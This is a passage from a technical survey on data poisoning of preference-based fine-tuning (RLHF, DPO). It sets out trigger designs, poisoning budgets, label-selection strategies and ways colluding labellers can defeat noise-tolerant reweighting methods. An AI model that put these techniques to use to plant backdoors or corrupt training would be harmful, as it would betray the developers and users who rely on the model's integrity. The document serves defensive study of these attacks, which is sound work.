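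Measurements by Baumgärtner and colleagues help explain this gap. They tried to make an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model promote or disparage entities such as Coca-Cola and Pfizer. They added 3,500 preference pairs (1%) to a dataset of Reddit answers, or 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data, and also put planted responses into the supervised fine-tuning data. The resulting reward models preferred the planted responses to the original winners in 80–95% of comparisons on average, depending on the dataset and the sentiment.

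In each round of reinforcement learning, the language model generated 32 responses to each prompt and was then trained on the ones the reward model picked as best. An attack counted as successful if the mentions it sought were increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. Ten of the twelve attempts at favourable mentions ended at 95% or more, but unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

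A reward model can only reward what the language model writes. Attacks always succeeded when the fine-tuned model already made the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples. At that rate, a batch of 32 independent samples contains at least one such mention about 82% of the time, compared with 28% at a rate of 1% (an illustrative calculation, not a published result). A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests rarely complies, so a corrupted reward model has few harmful responses to reinforce.

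### Choosing which labels to flip

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who could reverse labels but not change prompts or responses. The attacker aimed to make a LLaMA-7B model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The attack reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, always in pairs where the shorter response was preferred. One version chose these pairs at random, while the other, RankPoison, chose pairs whose reversal was likely to lengthen the answers without damaging safety.

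| | Clean labels | Random choice of pairs | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Average length in tokens (word fragments) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Careful selection therefore produced more of the intended effect and less of the side effect that might have revealed the attack. This advantage did not hold at a 1% budget. The attacker also needed access to the whole preference dataset, which a single labeller would not normally have.

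With DPO, choosing which labels to flip can reduce the number an attacker needs by far more. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared poisoning randomly chosen pairs with poisoning the pairs on which a cleanly trained model had the largest margins, where reversing the labels produces the largest gradient factors.

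GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data gave an average rating of 3.42, about the same as poisoning a random 4% (3.43), while poisoning a random 0.5% gave 2.26. Selection therefore matched random poisoning with one-eighth as much poisoned data, but this result depends on long training and on the measure. After two passes, selected poisoning at 0.5% had hardly any more effect than random poisoning. When a clean reward model scored the responses instead, selected poisoning at 0.5% was somewhat less effective than random poisoning at 4%, even after five passes.

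The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train. Of the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on Mistral, 22% were also among the most influential for Gemma, and almost none were for Llama 2. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that an attacker could use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, but the low overlap suggests that this would often select many pairs that are not among the most influential for the closed model.

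In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning the most harmful conversations damaged the reward model about as much as poisoning random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of ordinary RLHF, a reward model and then PPO, make this kind of selection less effective.

### What a trigger saves

Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse far more labels when they left out the trigger and tried to make Mistral harmful on all prompts. Reversing a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. Randomly reversing half the labels leaves no overall preference for safety in the dataset, so the selected reversals did about as much damage as removing the safety signal entirely.

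A likely reason is the number of honest labels that contradict the attacker's. No honest pair contains the secret word, so the attacker supplies all the direct evidence about how to respond when it appears. Without such a trigger, each flipped label competes with honest labels on similar prompts.

Wang and colleagues' length attack fits this explanation. It worked without a trigger with 5% of the labels poisoned, but the honest labels did not strongly favor either longer or shorter responses. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 42% of test pairs, which is close to indifference, and the poisoned model did so in 50%. An attacker can therefore shift a weak or incidental preference with a share of poisoned labels that would barely change a strong one.

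### How the effects of chosen flips add up

Yang and colleagues analyze selection mathematically for log-linear DPO, the simplified setting from the first section. Each response has a feature vector ψ of length at most 1, and the model's adjustable parameters θ determine how much each feature raises a response's probability. For a pair of responses, Δψ is the difference between their feature vectors. The label o is +1 if it marks the first response as preferred and −1 if it marks the second.

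The gradient of the pair's DPO loss is −σ(−z) × oβΔψ. Reversing the label changes the signs of o and z, so the gradient becomes σ(z) × oβΔψ. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the flip:

change in gradient = [σ(z) + σ(−z)] × oβΔψ = oβΔψ

The bracket equals 1, as the first section noted, so the margin z drops out and an attacker can calculate each flip's contribution before training starts. Yang and colleagues prove a similar identity for reward models whose scores are linear in the features.

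Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular model, θ†. At θ†, the honest dataset has a gradient g† that pushes the model away. Training settles where the total gradient is zero, so θ† becomes the end point if the flips change the gradient by −g† in total. An approximate match brings training close to θ†, and Yang and colleagues bound the distance by the size of the mismatch.

This leads to a minimum budget. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2, so a single flip shifts the gradient by no more than 2β, and K flips shift it by no more than 2βK. If the attacker accepts a mismatch of up to ε, then

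K ≥ (‖g†‖ − ε) / 2β

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. With β = 0.1 and a g† of length 10, for instance, an exact attack takes at least 50 flips. It takes exactly 50 only if the dataset contains 50 pairs with the largest possible feature difference, all pointing in precisely the right direction. Otherwise the attacker needs more flips, or no set of flips will do. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case.

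The formula might seem to imply that a small β protects the model, since it weakens each flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues observed the opposite, that models trained with a lower β were easier to poison, and they explain that a lower β lets the model move further from its starting point. The bound is compatible with this. The honest pairs' part of g† is also proportional to β, so β largely cancels. What remains for each honest pair that the target contradicts is a factor σ(−z), which shrinks from nearly 1 towards one half as β falls. (This is a derivation from the formulas that leaves out DPO's regularisation term, not a published result.)

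For injected pairs, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. The minimum number of flips grows in the same way if the extra honest pairs resemble the existing ones, because g† is a sum over pairs. But a flip achieves more than an injection, since it removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. To overturn the majority among sixty honest chest-pain labels, an attacker must flip 31 or inject 61. (Both comparisons are derivations made here.)

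### Attacks since 2025

An attack triggered by a single secret word works only for people who know the word. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, instead used violent requests from angry users as the trigger. They planted a varied set of angry phrases in Anthropic's harmlessness data so that a model would comply with these requests however the users expressed their anger.

After DPO with 1% poison containing carefully chosen angry phrases, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 71.7% of violent requests with angry phrases that were not in its training data. With 10% poison, the figure was 85.6%. These rates overstate the trigger's effect, because the models also gave harmful responses to about a quarter of normal prompts, and a model whose poison had nothing to do with anger still responded harmfully to many of the same violent requests. That model's trigger was one rare word, and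 its rates were 47.8% at 1% poison and 51.2% at 10%. Randomly chosen angry phrases produced 62.4% and 63.4%. At 1%, most of the gain over the rare word came from using varied phrases, while at 10% choosing them carefully mattered more.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the attack with PPO. With 1% poison, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful responses to 65.5% of the requests with unseen phrases, compared with 43.7% for the rare-word attack. So this attack worked against PPO with less than 5% poison, though these experiments placed all the poison on violent prompts and used a different measure of harm.

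Sanderson and colleagues, whose dormant backdoor appeared in the first section, measured what an attacker gains by poisoning two training stages. Their DPO experiments used randomly chosen pairs and an ordinary English phrase as the trigger. On Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone made the model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that included the phrase. Poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs and 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning, or about 22 examples, raised this to 100%.

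With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data revived the dormant backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. The reward-model poison did little on its own, which supports the idea that reinforcement learning has to start from a model that sometimes produces the unwanted behaviour. That weak effect seems to conflict with the results of Rando and Tramèr, who also poisoned the fine-tuning data but reported that their attack worked without doing so. One difference is that Sanderson and colleagues had just trained their models on thousands of refusals, so the models may have complied too rarely for the reward model to reinforce compliance.

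A model can also absorb a poisoned preference without showing much of it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Dr. DPO, studied training data that both raises a model's benchmark scores and plants a backdoor. Most of their experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, where the backdoors worked on at least 82% of new prompts. They also poisoned 10% of the pairs for DPO to make the model speak negatively about AI whenever a prompt was about AI.

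After DPO, Pythia-2.8B gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, the share of responses expressing the negative view rose less, from 1% to 30% for Pythia and from 1% to 7% for Qwen.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the attacker's response by 2 and that of the alternative by 12, the margin grows by 10β, although the attacker's response has become less likely. Alternatively, the models may have partly memorised the poisoned pairs, since the figures near 100% come from pairs in the training data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it had only one run per model and did not test preferences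 on new pairs.

### What the budgets can and cannot tell a developer

| Study | Model and training | Trigger | Share of preference data poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO | Secret word | About 5% | Backdoor appears in the finished model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, best of 32 | None | 1% or 4.6%, injected | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
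| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | None | 5%, selected | 73.1% of answers become longer |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Secret word | 0.5%, selected | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, DPO | None | 25%, selected | Same as 50% random flips |
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Angry phrasing | 1% | 71.7% harmful responses with unseen triggers |
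| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, DPO | Ordinary phrase | 1.5% | 92.8% compliance with harmful requests |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Topic of AI | 10% | 30% and 7% negative responses |

The table does not establish a safe threshold. The studies measure success differently, and even random poisoning of DPO with a trigger required 4–5% of the data in one study and 1.5% in another. PoisonBench, the benchmark from the first section, does test many models against the same attacks, and a later section covers its results.

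All these experiments altered fixed datasets, so they provide little direct evidence about votes from the users of a live product. Rando and Tramèr's labeller has roughly the same powers as such a user, and Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data could become harder to check if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users. At a share of 0.5%, an attacker would need 5,000 of every million votes. That is a lot for one person, but perhaps not for someone with many accounts. The attacker would need fewer if the developer filtered the votes down to a smaller training set and the attacker's votes survived the filtering.

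### Does a tolerance for noise protect against poisoning?

Rando and Tramèr's attack needed to poison 5% of the data. They conjectured that RLHF is resilient to poisoning because it already has to cope with noisy labels, since people often disagree about which response is less harmful. Their conjecture was about ordinary RLHF, not the noise-tolerant methods of the previous section. Pathmanathan and colleagues found some support for it, since random poisoning of DPO also took about 4–5% of the data in their experiments.

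Rando and Tramèr's own results suggest that noise tolerance is not what protected the finished model. The reward model learns from the noisy labels, so noise tolerance should have protected it first, yet poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it. The finished model's resistance is easier to explain by how rarely it produced harmful responses for the reward model to reinforce. The DPO results support noise tolerance only when the poisoned pairs are chosen at random. An attacker who selected the pairs needed far fewer of them.

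Random errors in the honest labels may even reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip, because each error shrinks the majority the attacker has to overcome. If all sixty chest-pain labels are right, an attacker has to flip 31 of them to reverse the majority. If random errors have already reversed six, 25 more are enough. This calculation is illustrative, not a published result.

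## When does a reweighting method trust the attacker's labels?

Noise-tolerant methods weight a label by how well it fits the model being trained, sometimes combined with the labeller's record. They have no information about why the labeller chose it. An attacker's label therefore gains weight if the model already predicts it and loses weight if the model predicts the opposite. The model's prediction depends largely on the honest labels for similar prompts. Except where the text names a source, the calculations below are derived from the methods' formulas and are not published findings.

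### How agreement turns into weight

RE-PO weights each label by w, the estimated probability that the label is correct. It calculates w from the labeller's reliability and p, the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference. Suppose an attacker with a reliability of 0.8 reverses the label on the chest-pain pair. If the model gives the reversed label a probability of 0.05, w is 0.17. If the model has come to favour the attacker's answer and gives the reversed label a probability of 0.95, w is 0.99.

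A label with a weight of w = 0.17 still pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, because the gradient factor is w − p = 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12. Under DPO the factor would be 0.95, so the push under RE-PO is about 13% as strong.

The formula discounts whichever label disagrees with the model. Once the model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.95, the honest label on the same pair has a p of 0.05, so it gets a weight of 0.17 and loses 87% of its influence.

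When DPO training begins, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every p is 0.5. At that point w equals the labeller's reliability. Cao and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, which limits early damage from wrong labels. The weights start to distinguish between a labeller's labels only after training has changed the model, so they depend on which labels changed it.

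Dr. DPO has the same dependence, although it keeps no record of labellers. At the default setting, β′ = 1, it weights a label in proportion to σ(z), where z is the pair's margin. Suppose the model has fitted a poisoned pair to a margin of 3, while an honest pair on a related prompt has a margin of −1 because it contradicts what the model has learned. The poisoned pair then outweighs the honest one by about 3.5 to 1, or by about 12.5 to 1 at β′ = 0.5.

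These ratios exaggerate how much the poisoned pair itself moves the model. At β′ = 1, its push is proportional to σ(3)σ(−3), or 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the honest pair. Under DPO, the poisoned pair's push would also be 0.05, but the honest pair's would be 0.73. Most of the harm therefore comes from giving less weight to honest labels that disagree with the model.

### The majority among similar prompts

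Consider a group of prompts that the model treats alike, so that a single probability P describes how strongly it favours the attacker's answer. The attacker supplied a share s of the group's labels, and honest labellers supplied the rest. Training settles where the two sides' pushes balance. For DPO, this happens when s(1 − P) = (1 − s)P, which gives P = s. The same calculation for the methods that assume an error rate ε gives

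cDPO: P − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(s − ½)

rDPO: P − ½ = (s − ½) / (1 − 2ε)

RE-PO with a fixed reliability η for everyone has the same balance point as rDPO with ε = 1 − η. If the rDPO formula gives at least 1 or at most 0, the margin grows in size without limit and P approaches 100% or 0%, respectively. The table shows where P would end up.

| Attacker's share of the group's labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
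|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 32% | 44% | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2, or RE-PO, η fixed at 0.8 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 2% | 12% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every method in the table except DPO and cDPO enlarges the majority's lead, whoever holds it. This helps when labels are flipped at random. For example, if errors have reversed 20% of the labels in a group where everyone would choose the same answer, rDPO restores the lost 20 points. But the same correction removes the remaining honest influence when an attacker holds 80% of the labels. Dr. DPO is the most extreme case. At β′ = 1 it maximises the average probability that the model gives to the labels, which is highest when the model gives all its probability to the majority's answer. cDPO moves the model's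 preference in every group towards 50/50, which weakens both the attacker's majorities and the honest ones.

In a real network, what the model learns about one group affects what it learns about others, and training stops before every group has settled. The table therefore indicates the direction of each method's effect but not its size.

The attacker's share of the whole dataset does not appear in these formulas. In the earlier 1,000-pair example, the attacker reversed 50 of the 60 chest-pain labels, which is 83% of that group but only 5% of the data. DPO would learn an 83% probability that the attacker's answer is preferred. rDPO would raise this to 87%, even if the developer had set ε to the correct overall rate of 5%.

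With a trigger, an attacker needs few labels to form a majority among the pairs that contain it. An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset of 100,000 pairs has 1,000 labels. If all of them contain a word that no honest prompt contains, the attacker has supplied every label in that group, and a method that looks for disagreement will find none there. If the trigger is a common phrase or topic, some honest pairs will contain it too. If 500 honest pairs do and the attacker adds 1,000, the attacker has two-thirds of the labels, and rDPO with ε = 0.2 would turn that share into a probability of 78%.

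Research on noisy labels in image classification relies on a similar assumption about majorities. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that methods that trust low-loss examples assume most labels within each labelled class are correct. They also point out that a correct example from an under-represented group may have a high loss. On an imbalanced version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network gave large losses to correctly labelled examples of the rarer digits. Honest labels in a group dominated by an attacker may also have high losses, so ROPO's filter, which discards the pairs with the highest losses, could remove them altogether.

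### A constant push and a ceiling

rDPO adds a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the factor that scales each pair's gradient in DPO. When ε = 0.3, the constant is 0.75, so a pair that the model has already fitted to a margin of 3 has a factor of 0.80 instead of 0.05. When flips are independent of content, the constant's effects on right and wrong labels for similar prompts partly cancel, and what remains compensates for the flips. On prompts with a secret trigger, there are no honest labels to cancel the attacker's, so rDPO keeps training the model toward the backdoor with a factor of at least 0.75, even after the model has learned it and DPO's factor has shrunk.

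In the log-linear setting of Yang and colleagues, each flip also shifts the gradient by a fixed vector that is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as long under rDPO as under DPO, or 2.5 times at ε = 0.3. Honest labels also have a larger effect under rDPO, so the attacker's advantage is less than 2.5-fold. To make the model favour the attacker's answer with 95% probability across sixty chest-pain pairs, the attacker would need 57 flips under DPO and 41 under rDPO. Both methods require 31 flips for a bare majority. A developer who sets ε high as a precaution against attack therefore makes it easier for an attacker with a local majority to make the model highly confident in the attacker's answer.

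Label smoothing, as used in cDPO, has the opposite effect. It stops strengthening a labelled preference once the model gives that preference a probability of 1 − ε, or 70% at ε = 0.3, so it limits how strongly a backdoor can be trained even when its labels are uncontested.

The ceiling may still be too high to protect the finished model. The 70% preference is measured relative to the reference model and corresponds to a margin of 0.85. With β = 0.1, that margin means the odds of the attacker's response over the alternative are about 4,800 times higher than in the reference model. Whether the model then produces such responses depends on how unlikely they were to begin with.

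### A labeller who is honest elsewhere

RE-PO is supposed to identify bad labellers by their records. To see how an attacker would fare, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on every pair and does not change. If a share h of a labeller's labels agrees with the model, the labeller's estimated reliability settles at (h − 0.05)/0.9, limited to the range 0 to 1.

| Labels that agree with the model | Reliability | Weight of a label that disagrees | Push of that label (0.95 under DPO) |
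|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The method works well in the bottom rows. Someone who answers at random has no influence, and RE-PO learns the opposite of what a constant liar says.

The top row describes an attacker who reverses the label on every chest-pain pair and labels everything else correctly. Chest-pain pairs make up 6% of the example dataset, so the attacker agrees with the model 94% of the time, and the false labels keep 81% of the push they would have under DPO. The second row could describe an honest worker who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and gets half of those wrong. RE-PO assigns this worker a lower reliability than the attacker, and the attacker's false labels have almost twice the push of the worker's mistakes.

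The attacker's reliability score is accurate, since 94% of the labels are correct. But the score averages over all topics, and the attacker cares about only one of them.

Older methods for combining crowdsourced answers have the same weakness. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Dawid–Skene method gives little influence to labellers who always disagree with the rest, but labellers who agree on some items can keep their influence on other items. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes the same way of evading a reliability model.

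Without labeller identities, RE-PO cannot make even this distinction. Cao and colleagues note that a single shared reliability amounts to an average of the labellers' reliabilities, weighted by how many labels each one supplied. An attacker who supplied 1% of the labels could lower that average by at most one percentage point, and RE-PO would then assign the attacker's labels the same reliability as everyone else's.

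### Why collusion breaks reliability estimates

Agreement among labellers is good evidence only if they did not make the same mistake for the same reason. In the standard Dawid–Skene model, labellers' errors are independent given the true answer, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a 2024 review by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues. Under that assumption, if three labellers are each right 80% of the time and all choose response A, the odds in favour of A are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, provided both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand. If the three follow a shared plan, their agreement is evidence only of what the plan was. The review calls collusion "particularly detrimental" to methods that rely on independence. Honest labellers can also violate the assumption, for instance if they had similar training.

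Collusion also creates a feedback loop. Many methods for combining answers alternate between computing a weighted consensus and giving more weight to the workers closest to it. A colluding group that pulls the consensus towards its own answers therefore gains weight in the next round.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested two such methods and noted that most assume well-meaning workers and random errors. In one dataset, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per document. Malicious workers substantially increased the error of the combined ratings when they made up 10% of the workforce. This was a demanding test because, in the strongest form of the attack, the attacker knew the method and every honest rating. The data were also numerical ratings with many answers per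 item, so the effect may differ in size for preference pairs.

RE-PO checks labellers against the model, not against each other, so colluding labellers can raise each other's estimated reliability without labelling the same pairs. If their labels on different pairs teach the model the same pattern, the model's predictions match their labels, and RE-PO rates all of them as more reliable.

The same process can discredit an honest expert. Suppose a doctor labels only chest-pain pairs, and the model has come to favour the attackers' answer with a probability of 95%. If the doctor's estimated reliability starts at 0.9 and the model doesn't change, RE-PO's gradual updates lower that estimate below 0.5 after seven batches that include the doctor's labels. From then on, each of the doctor's correct labels pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

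If the doctor's labels move the model back before the reliability falls below 0.5, they continue to count in the right direction. If the reliability falls below 0.5 first, the error reinforces itself.

The data can favour the wrong outcome. RE-PO can explain the disagreement by treating the attackers as reliable and the doctor as always wrong, or by treating the doctor as reliable and the attackers as occasionally mistaken. If specialists like the doctor supply all the honest chest-pain labels, and the attackers label other topics correctly, the first explanation fits every label perfectly, while the second leaves the attackers' chest-pain labels as unexplained errors. More data of the same kind would not help, because honest labellers with a good record on other topics would have to label some chest-pain pairs too.

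The classic crowdsourcing models have a simpler version of this problem, because their equations alone sometimes fit a set of answers and the same answers all reversed equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that researchers resolve the ambiguity with an extra assumption, such as that a particular labeller is right more than half the time. RE-PO instead relies on starting reliabilities of at least 0.5 and a starting model with reasonable preferences.

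### What the model learns first

All margins start at zero, so the patterns that a model learns early gain weight first. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that backdoors are often among those patterns. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes over the data. In six, the poisoned-image loss was almost zero after two passes. The loss fell faster for stronger attacks.

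Li and colleagues argue that this is close to unavoidable because a backdoor ties one feature to one outcome, which makes it simpler to learn than the ordinary task. An attack that was hard to learn would need more poisoned data. But some of the attacks they tested were learned more slowly, and individual poisoned images could still have a high loss.

Later work found clearer exceptions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, report that models learned poisoned images faster than clean ones in most cases, and more so at higher poisoning rates, but not always. With BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small patch on the image, the loss on poisoned training images did not fall below the loss on clean ones, perhaps because routine cropping during training sometimes removed the patch. In another attack, which left the poisoned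 images correctly labelled, the 500 images that Li and colleagues' method selected for their low early loss were all clean when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, but all poisoned when the rate was 10%.

A small attack can therefore succeed without being learned unusually fast. These results also come from classifiers with a fixed set of classes, so they are only indirect evidence about language models trained on preference pairs. However, the formulas can give an attacker's labels high weights even if the model learns them slowly. If no honest labels contradict them, the model will eventually agree with them, and their weights will then be high.

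Learning speed matters more when honest labels compete with the attacker's, though how much depends on the method. With a fixed reliability, RE-PO has only one balance point for each group in the table above, so the order of learning does not change the final result. With Dr. DPO, the order can change the result when β′ is below 1. At β′ = 0.5, the honest majority in a group wins if the model starts without a preference, but an attacker with 40% of the labels wins if the model already gives the attacker's answer a probability above 60%. The model might acquire that early preference from related pairs on which no honest labels competed with the attacker's. Since the best β′ falls as the share of random flips rises, a developer who expects many errors has a reason to choose a β′ low enough for an early preference to affect the result.

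### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which clean data helps an attacker, even though it reduces the attacker's share of the data and so normally seems like a safeguard. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to continue lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. Every prompt mentioned the name Michael, but the resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

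After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name, it answered in German for 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time, so neither longer training nor more poisoned data explains the difference.

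Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the unusual behaviour goes with. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, so the behaviour could belong to either. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simplified regression model, they write the share of the behaviour that the trigger transmits as

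L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones with q = 1.

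The effect depends on a trigger that is absent from the clean data. Removing the names from all examples reduced the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings tested. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones for the backdoor to appear.

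Preference data can have the same structure. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, for instance, the preferred response to a harmful request is compliance if the request contains a secret word, while for similar requests without the word it is refusal. A noise-tolerant method that makes the model fit the ordinary requests more accurately could sharpen that contrast. Clarke and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments used small models and example answers rather than preference pairs, and no noise-tolerant methods. More clean data does not always help the attacker, since Rando and Tramèr generally had to poison about 5% of the data for the backdoor to reach the finished model.

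If the regression model did apply, it would also suggest that reducing the weight of poisoned examples helps only a little when there are many of them. In the formula, halving the weight of the 5,000 poisoned examples is the same as removing half of them, and lowers the result from 76% to 62%.

### Flips that the methods suppress

The attacker is much weaker without a trigger or a concentrated target. If an attacker scatters flips across the dataset, honest labels keep the majority on every kind of prompt, and the model learns the preferences they express. Under DPO, a flipped label with a margin of −3 has a push of 0.95. RE-PO with a reliability of 0.8 reduces this to about 0.12, and Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 reduces it to about 0.05. ROPO's filter would probably discard the pair.

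These methods can therefore weaken some of the flips that do the most damage under ordinary training, such as the large-margin pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues selected. RE-PO and Dr. DPO discount these labels most when there is no trigger. If the poisoned prompts contain a trigger, the model can learn a separate rule for them, and the margins on the poisoned pairs turn positive. rDPO does not weaken these flips in either case, since at ε = 0.3 its constant raises the push of the flipped label from 0.95 to 1.70.

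The protection is also missing at the start of training, when every margin is zero. RW-DPO avoids this by beginning with an ordinary DPO fit, but that fit will already reflect the attacker's labels wherever they are the local majority.

Pairs on which people have no strong preference stay vulnerable to attack for longer. If the model gives each response a probability of about 50%, RE-PO and Dr. DPO have no basis for discounting either label. The length attack by Wang and colleagues targeted a preference of this kind. A modest number of flipped labels can create a majority for the attacker's side, and a method that enlarges majorities would then increase it.

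## What happened when noise-tolerant methods were tested on targeted flips?

According to the formulas in the previous section, several noise-tolerant methods should strengthen an attacker who holds a local majority. Few experiments have checked this. Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in October 2026, testing existing methods alongside their own defence. They trained the same model with each method on random flips and on two kinds of deliberately chosen flips.

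Yang and colleagues tested existing methods including rDPO, which they call NR-DPO, and Dr. DPO. Two others, WDPO and KLDPO, are from 2025 and address a different problem, where preferences during use differ from those in the training data. They also tested regularised DPO, which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The design of the comparison

The 160,000 training pairs came from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit. Yang and colleagues trained only 384 weights rather than a language model. A small frozen network turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, with one weight for each number. This is the log-linear setting from earlier sections, where each flip shifts DPO's gradient by a fixed vector.

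They reversed 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three different ways. Random flips could fall on any pair. Highest-impact flips fell on the pairs whose two responses had the most different features, because reversing those labels shifts the gradient most. Target-policy flips had a combined effect that steered training towards the opposite of the clean model, which is the model DPO produces from the unaltered labels. This target is as far from the reference model as the clean model is, but in the opposite direction, so the attacker wants training to teach the reverse of what the honest labels teach.

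The attack required knowledge of the whole dataset and the clean model. Because it was designed only against ordinary DPO, and every method used the same attacked labels, any extra damage under rDPO or Dr. DPO comes from the method itself. rDPO was given the exact flip rate of 30%, and Dr. DPO used its default setting, β′ = 1.

To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues gave each trained model 5,000 held-out prompts, each with a fixed list of 100 responses. Two of the responses belonged to the prompt, and the other 98 came at random from the pool of training responses. A model spreads its probability over the list, and the candidate-set KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the result with the clean model's:

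candidate-set KL = average over prompts of Σ p_clean × log(p_clean / p_trained)

where the sum runs over the 100 responses. Identical models score 0. With a score of 0.04, the trained model gives the responses that the clean model favours about 96% of the probability that the clean model gives them, on a geometric average. With a score of 1.08, it gives them about a third. (These conversions follow from the formula.)

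### Better on random flips, worse on chosen ones

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Target-policy flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

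On random flips, rDPO cut DPO's score to a quarter, as its designers intended. On the highest-impact flips it nearly doubled the score, and on the target-policy flips it multiplied it by 3.7, from 0.289 to 1.079. The developer in this test knew exactly how many labels were wrong, but would have had a better result by assuming an error rate of zero, which makes rDPO the same as DPO. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to flips that break rDPO's assumption of independent errors, which agrees with the formulas in the previous section.

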